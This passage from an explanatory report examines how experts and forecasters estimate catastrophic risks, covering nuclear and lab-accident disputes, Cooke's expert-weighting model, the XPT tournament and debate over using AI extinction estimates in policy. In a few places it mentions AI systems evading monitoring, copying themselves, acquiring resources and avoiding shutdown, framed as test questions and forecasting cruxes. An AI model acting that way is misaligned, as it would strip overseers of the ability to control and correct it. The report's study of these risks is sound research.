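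The mean of 29.2% may partly reflect people who answered 50% because they had no idea. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with one in each of the neighbouring ranges. If all 13 people answered 50% for that reason, the mean among everyone else was about 25%.

Lugar cautioned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite it, most without criticism. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) collected citations of the survey, including a paper that gives 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered attacks anywhere in the world.

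### Reactor meltdowns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 reactor safety study was the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment, according to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). Its analysts traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and estimated a probability for each step. They put the total risk at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

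At that rate, we would expect about one meltdown in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's power reactors have now run. Five reactors melted down in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. A single tsunami disabled the Fukushima reactors, so it is more reasonable to count three accidents than five independent meltdowns. The chance of at least three accidents is 8%, compared with 0.4% for five or more independent meltdowns.

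The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the analysts studied two American reactors and not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the estimated rate implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The estimate was probably too low for the world, but the American record does not refute it. Fukushima shows how multiplying small probabilities can understate risk. If a cooling system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 years for unrelated reasons, they will almost never fail together, but one flood can destroy both.

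### Virologists judging their own experiments

The same problem was central to a dispute about experiments that enable bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. These experiments are a form of "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. The US government paused new funding for this kind of work in 2014. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) then estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection that spread to others would occur at his own laboratory in Rotterdam less than once in 33 billion years.

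Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied two numbers. American high-security laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per year. Models suggested that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak 5% to 60% of the time. They also estimated the death toll of a pandemic by assuming that it would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. (They printed a minimum of 2 million deaths, but these inputs give about 17 million.)

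Fouchier started from the same laboratory data and lowered the risk estimate step by step, by a total factor of about 40 million for a ten-person laboratory like his. The last column of the table summarises the objections in Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
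| None of the four infections was viral, so he counted "less than one" | 4 | Zero infections in so few years does not prove a low rate |
| Risk depends on the number of people with access | 3.4 | Those people spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination prevents infections | 2.9 | Many workers in the original data already had such protection |
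| Antiviral drugs prevent infections | 5 | Same |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | The factor is probably 5 to 8 |
| Workers go into quarantine after exposure | 100 | There are no data, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The altered virus spreads less easily | 2 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

The first objection relies on the rule that if an accident has not happened in N years, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 3/N, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of N years without an accident. There were no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, so the limit is 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. The lack of infections therefore does little to justify a lower estimate.

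Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100 and the factor of 10. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400 instead of 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that the effectiveness of individual safety measures was unknown, but called his estimates conservative.

His calculation also assumes that each safeguard would work even when the others failed. Suppose treatment and quarantine together make an outbreak 10,000 times less likely, but one infection in a hundred goes unnoticed. Those unnoticed infections are as dangerous as they would be without the safeguards, so the total risk falls only about 100-fold. This is a realistic concern. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory without realising what it was. Vaccinating that laboratory's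 staff does not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

Fouchier had good arguments on other points. His laboratory had more safeguards than most of those in the data, and the 60% death rate came from recorded cases of bird flu, which may leave out mild ones. Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figures might be too high for such reasons. But Fouchier's argument that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people also weakened the case for the research, which was supposed to show which viruses threaten people. He declared that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Researchers with a stake in their work may be biased, as critics of AI companies also argue, but readers can check each assumption here.

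Events have not settled the dispute. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on such bird flu viruses in 2017. Even if each laboratory had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, the chance of one from all 14 in a decade would be only 13%. The same paper mentions laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, so infections sometimes get past the safeguards.

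A later and more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives its result as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research in the United States. Even the lower figure is more than 60,000 times the risk that ten laboratories like Fouchier's would pose by his calculation.

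### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Because events rarely settle such disputes, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts on other questions. In his "classical model", experts answer the target questions along with "seed questions" from their field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the true value, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is calibrated, about that share of the true answers should fall into each range. The organisers measure how far the actual shares differ from these with

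T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 20 seed questions. Anna's four ranges contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers, which gives her a T of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83. Ben's contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true answers fall outside his 90% ranges, compared with the two expected from a well-calibrated expert, so his T is 12.4 and his calibration score is 0.006.

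The second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could stay calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. On each question, this information score is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the four ranges, where r is the share of all plausible values that a range covers. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100 and Anna answers 20, 50 and 80, she scores 0.23. If Ben answers 45, 50 and 55, he scores 1.76.

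An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. If those information scores are typical, Anna gets 95% of the weight and Ben gets 5%, because his narrow ranges don't make up for how often they miss the true answer. If Anna gives a disaster a 10% chance and Ben gives it 1%, the combined estimate is 9.5%, compared with 5.5% for a simple average. The organisers can also exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

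### Does the weighting work?

Experts evidently need to be tested, since Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores improves the result much.

In the older studies, the weighted forecast beat the simple average in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the analysts judged the forecasts by the model's own formula and on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, so the comparison was not an independent test.

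In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) dealt with the second problem by using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. The weighted forecast beat the simple average in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. The weighted forecast was less well calibrated than the simple average on the test questions, but it won because its ranges were much narrower. Narrow ranges are useful for many decisions, but an official planning for a catastrophe may care more about whether events outside the range happen as rarely as the experts claim.

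Another weakness is that many studies use only about ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. It also cites several studies in which simple averages did about as well as weighted ones.

Related questions make this problem worse because, as with the ESPAI's milestones, one surprise can produce many errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. If Anna and Ben's 20 questions were equivalent to 12, Calleo's simplest correction would multiply each T by 12/20. This would raise Ben's calibration score from 0.006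 to 0.06 and his weight from 5% to about a third.

### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

To use the model on AI catastrophe, organisers would first need seed questions similar to those about the catastrophe itself, rather than trivia or facts that an expert can remember. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the model on foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts reply but becomes known later.

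For AI, organisers could ask how often next year's models will evade monitoring in a particular test, how much money AI-assisted fraud will cost, or how many days companies will take to withdraw a system after discovering a dangerous flaw. These questions cover different steps towards a catastrophe, including what AI can do, whether people can control it and how well they respond. Asking only about benchmark scores would reward people who know what AI can do. The questions would also have to depend on different causes. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

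Estimates of rare events are especially hard to test. The model's usual format checks whether experts' 5% and 95% limits are accurate, which gives little information about how well they judge a 1% risk. Suppose two experts each assign a 1% chance to a set of events, but the first expert's events happen 1% of the time and the second's happen 3% of the time. On 20 independent questions, there is an 82% chance that none of the first expert's events happens and a 54% chance that none of the second's does, so both may easily have perfect records. Organisers would need hundreds of questions to tell the two apart reliably.

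Even hundreds of questions might not resemble the target closely enough. Colson and Cooke say that experts can suitably judge how toxic a new substance is to humans, because scientists have related measurements, such as its toxicity in other animals. They also warn that nobody may have expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour, as an AI catastrophe would. All the measurements available for AI come from systems that people have so far been able to switch off, so an expert who predicts those systems well may still be wrong about one that people cannot switch off.

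Organisers could reasonably use the model for the earlier steps and report the last step separately, as untested opinion. The XPT's organisers took a simpler approach and asked participants short-run questions as well as questions about extinction.

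## Does accuracy on short-run questions show whose catastrophe estimate to trust?

The XPT's superforecasters put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and its AI experts put it at 3%. Both groups also forecast events of the next few years and were about equally accurate, so their short-run accuracy doesn't give a reason to prefer either estimate for 2100.

### How the tournament worked

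From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that title through accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats, and about 30 specialised in AI.

All participants estimated the probability of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each answered a selection of shorter-run questions. In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' predictions. They could revise their numbers at each stage. They also wrote more than five million words of explanation, and the institute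 paid cash prizes to people whose comments their teammates voted most useful.

The table gives the final medians for AI, from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. "Extinction" includes a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
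| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. In the first stage, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the experts' was 6%, or 12 times as high. By the end, the experts' median was 8 times as high. Karger gives this change little weight because news about AI safety during the tournament might have caused it.

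Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Karger points out that past asteroid impacts provide a base rate for this risk, while nothing comparable exists for AI. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so general views about how fragile the world is may explain part of the gap between the groups.

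Selection may explain another part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% against 19%), so those who stayed were unusually willing to spend months on the subject. But selection could also have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks.

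### Accuracy by mid-2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

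The questions could detect large differences in skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Yet when asked for percentages rather than odds, this least accurate group gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI, between the medians of the other two groups.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

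This result shows that a good short-run score can reveal little about how well someone forecasts catastrophes. An algorithm that assumes no change gives human extinction a probability of zero, yet it will score well on questions about disasters until one happens. A forecaster could likewise build an excellent record in quiet years just by predicting that no disaster will occur.

The groups did differ on particular subjects. The last two columns of the next table show the probability each group assigned to what happened for the AI questions, and each group's median forecast for the climate questions.

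| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | AI's score by the deadline | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | AI's score by the deadline | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | AI's score by the deadline | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level result in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
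| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

In every row, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, as the ESPAI's respondents had, and both overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture.

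The experts' better results on AI do not settle whom to trust about AI. The four AI outcomes largely have one cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities. The outcomes are also evidence about the speed of AI progress, which someone can predict correctly while misjudging the danger.

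In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. This suggests that correcting the superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress would raise their estimate several times over but still leave it well below the experts'.

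### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

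That is a sensible conclusion, but it does not mean that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging these risks. The study may have been too small to find a link. With 169 participants, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also hides part of any real link, because accuracy on a few dozen questions is an imperfect measure of skill. If R is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill, then

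observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If R is a quarter, a true correlation of −0.3 between skill and estimated risk would appear as −0.15, and the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. A quarter is a guess, but R is probably low, because one surprise can decide several questions at once. A correlation of −0.3 would be large enough to matter. If one standard deviation in the participants' estimates is a factor of ten, a person one standard deviation more skilled than another would typically give an estimate half as large.

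Most participants forecast about equally well, which makes the problem worse. The institute had few really poor forecasters whose views it could compare with those of the good ones.

Karger had predicted a muddled result for another reason. The institute found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third had nearly the same median short-run forecasts. If two people give an event the same probability, its outcome cannot show which of them is the better forecaster, however many such questions they answer. The questions on which groups do disagree tend to resolve much later. For example, the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

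Other forecasting records don't clearly favor higher or lower risk estimates either. A commenter on the XPT announcement named four forecasters or forecasting groups that seemed to stand out after a 2023 contest, and observed that three of them gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter did not know the estimates of the fourth, Karger. They also acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that their own higher estimates might have made them more likely to notice the pattern.

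### How many centuries would a direct test take?

The most convincing test would be to count how often extinction happens across many independent copies of the world in 2022, each running until 2100. Each copy in which humanity survives would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or 1.027 to 1. Each copy in which AI causes extinction would favour the experts' estimate by 3 ÷ 0.38, or 7.9 to 1.

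If the true probability is p and the rival estimate is q, the average evidence from each copy, measured as the logarithm of these ratios, is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With p at 3% and q at 0.38%, this comes to 0.036 per copy. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so if p is correct, it would take about 83 copies on average to reach evidence of 20 to 1. Two or three of those copies would be expected to end in extinction, compared with 0.3 under the superforecasters' estimate. If the superforecasters are right, each copy provides only 0.0187, so about 160 are needed. Running 83 trials of 78 years one after another would take almost 6,500 years.

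We can observe only one world, so survival to 2100 would favor the superforecasters' estimate only slightly. Someone who now thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should, if still alive in 2100, give the superforecasters' estimate a 50.7% chance of being right.

Forecasts of less extreme events are easier to test, but they would still take too many trials. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' estimate is 2.13% and the experts' is 12%. Telling these apart would take about 26 trials if the experts are right and about 45 if the superforecasters are. An earlier deadline doesn't help, because the probabilities are lower too. If the world reaches 2030 without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1.

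### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody can grade forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate groups and paying each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median. Because she expects the others to be skilled and to try hard, her best strategy should be to work out the truth and assume they will find it too. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends this kind of measure for long-range scenarios and other subjects that are hard to score in the ordinary way.

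The method resembles a contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which people win by picking the faces that other entrants will find prettiest. Such a contest can have several stable results, where nobody gains by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. The two low-effort results stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard and expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

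That last condition is the weak point when the subject is AI risk. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best answer is

f = (α × T + π × M) ÷ (α + π)

where T is her own best estimate, M is what she expects the others to say on average, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. If she expects M to equal T, she writes down what she believes. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 3%, expects the others to say 0.5%, and weighs the prize four times as heavily as the truth should answer 1%. Superforecasters and experts know that they disagree about AI, so many of them would expect M and T to differ.

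Karger and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to expect bias from people with excellent forecasting records. This is convincing for questions like the ones they earned those records on, but much less convincing for questions about human extinction. The model also assumes that each person's information is right on average. If everyone relies on the same misleading evidence, larger prizes will make them study it harder and agree more closely on the wrong number.

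Similarly, a person gains nothing from using facts that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. However, this helps only with facts that can be found and passed on. An expert's sense of how an AI system is likely to fail, developed over years of work with such systems, may be hard to share.

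The method has passed a test on short-run questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly divided people into three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The first two groups had almost identical median errors, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

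This shows that people will make an effort to predict a skilled panel. But the superforecasters on that panel were more accurate than any of the three groups, so trying to match them also brought people's forecasts closer to the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel is wrong. In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams gave similar estimates, which Karger and colleagues think still look sensible in hindsight, but nobody could observe how many people would have died under policies the country did not adopt.

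### Do good reciprocal scores support the lower estimate?

XPT participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the other participants' forecasts separately. A person could therefore honestly give 3% as her own estimate of a risk and predict 0.5% for the superforecasters, without losing money for it. Her score on the predictions measures how well she knows other people's opinions. It supports her own estimate only if people who predict others' opinions well also judge the risk well.

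In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the 5 experts. If reciprocal scores reflect accuracy about the distant future, the true risk is probably lower than the superforecasters' overall median of 0.38%.

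There are good reasons to doubt that short-run accuracy shows whose catastrophe estimate to trust. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. The institute acknowledges that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which could explain their advantage.

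A low estimate of risk may even cause a high score for predicting other people's forecasts, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. A participant who puts the risk at 0.4% may guess that others' answers are similar, and she will be right about the superforecasters without any insight into their thinking. A participant who believes the risk is 20% will probably guess too high for everyone. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts. These participants also made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them.

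That could be true of the worried participants, but someone who puts the risk near zero is just as free from embarrassment. The pattern would also appear if the worried participants were right and most of the danger came later in the century. Misjudging colleagues' opinions is only weak evidence of being wrong about AI.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The XPT's format may have made it hard for people to persuade each other. One participant recalled in the comments that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Staff at Open Philanthropy (the funder) and other people in effective altruism recommended 11 worried experts. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters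 and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below 1 million or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4, not to the arguments they had heard.

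Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. Both groups also thought AI would probably become powerful, but they differed on what would follow. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

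The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer. The worried group put the chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Some of the agreement arises because these outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, but the sceptics evidently do not consider AI harmless. They expect the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and they distrust arguments with many steps. The worried participants reason that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

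### What would change their minds by 2030?

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar body, will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Karger says that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is roughly 0.1%. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding.

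The institute calculated that the answer to this question should reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The expected change is small partly because a positive answer would alarm both groups, leaving much of the gap in place.

Questions that would greatly change each person's estimate also may not bring people into agreement. To illustrate a fairly informative question, the institute describes two imaginary participants, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. The worried one starts at 25%, and would move to 6.2% if her crux happens and 29.7% if it does not. The sceptic starts at 1%, and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. If both events happened, the two would nearly agree. But if the events are independent and each affects only one participant's estimate, there is a 64% chance that neither happens, which would leave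 the two further apart than they started.

The two groups also cared about different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, although a war of at least a year between major powers would also have changed their estimates considerably. The sceptics were looking for evidence of lethal technologies or of real AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy or from many of the usual measures of its abilities, which short-run forecasting questions tend to cover. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable if the peers have found new evidence, but it could keep a whole community at the same estimate for years.

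None of the leading cruxes seems to have resolved yet, and most are due in 2030.

Readers of the results disagreed about what the sceptics' firmness proves. One commenter argued that if careful people with good records spend many hours on an argument and remain unmoved, the argument is probably weak. Another replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical. That greatly weakens the inference, because the arguments had already failed to persuade people who still gave very low estimates after the XPT, so a second failure was to be expected. The second failure is still some evidence, because more time could have exposed gaps in their first judgement. By the same reasoning, the worried experts' resistance to the sceptics' arguments counts slightly against the sceptics.

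### The XPT questions due in 2030

The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either result would test forecasts of AI progress, as judged by one person, rather than forecasts of catastrophe.

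Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of the US economy in software and information services, and the number of people in the labour force in rich countries. The answers could show whether AI is transforming the economy as quickly as some participants expected. Outside AI, the institute will grade forecasts of global temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen costs and carbon capture. It will also check whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties, and how many international health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

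The institute can then compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight. If the people who did best on the first 38 questions do no better than the others in 2030, short-run accuracy will be a poor guide to accuracy even over the rest of the decade, and there will be little reason to use it to choose between estimates for 2100.

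## Should estimates that cannot be checked guide decisions?

Governments have to choose AI policies long before anyone can check forecasts for 2100. Critics and defenders of the estimates disagree about whether officials should use them.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that principle, a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes an explanation to those who lose by it. Citing researchers' 5% estimate of the risk is an adequate explanation only if the researchers can justify that number.

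Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases in a "reference class", such as accidents among similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones happen. No comparable model exists for the behaviour of AI companies and governments.

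That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a record of accuracy. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by 2100, even after months of debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show which of them to trust. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the exact probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives less than 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very small risks. By their calculation, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of outscoring G under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

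These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, which makes the small difference between them hard to distinguish from luck. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 independent questions are enough under either rule. If the organisers ask only about events that rare, roughly 1,000 are enough. They could therefore, in principle, detect that someone exaggerates small risks. The more serious problem is that skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to AI.

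Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection among AI researchers. They say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but do not examine them because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

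They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' numbers. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. Instead, they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. The reader is right, because the prediction that restrictions would raise the risk has no reference class either.

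### Beliefs without frequencies

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability, in the sense of a degree of belief. On the Bayesian view, a person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another, and she must revise them when she learns something new:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

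Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.4% and another at 5%, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The first should move to about 2% and the second to about 21%. They agree about what the evidence means, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about ten because they started far apart. When there is little evidence, a person's estimate depends mostly on her starting estimate.

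A product manager at Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets people track who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to state them, but it applies mainly to forecasts that people can check. On the Bayesian view, "5%" is a meaningful report of what someone believes, but that does not give anyone else a reason to share the belief.

O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that researchers deserve such deference. They object that surveys like the ESPAI treat scientists as having privileged access to the future. Their objection draws on a finding from the sociology of technology, summed up as "distance lends enchantment", that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that is right, requiring researchers to give a percentage hides the uncertainty that officials most need to hear about.

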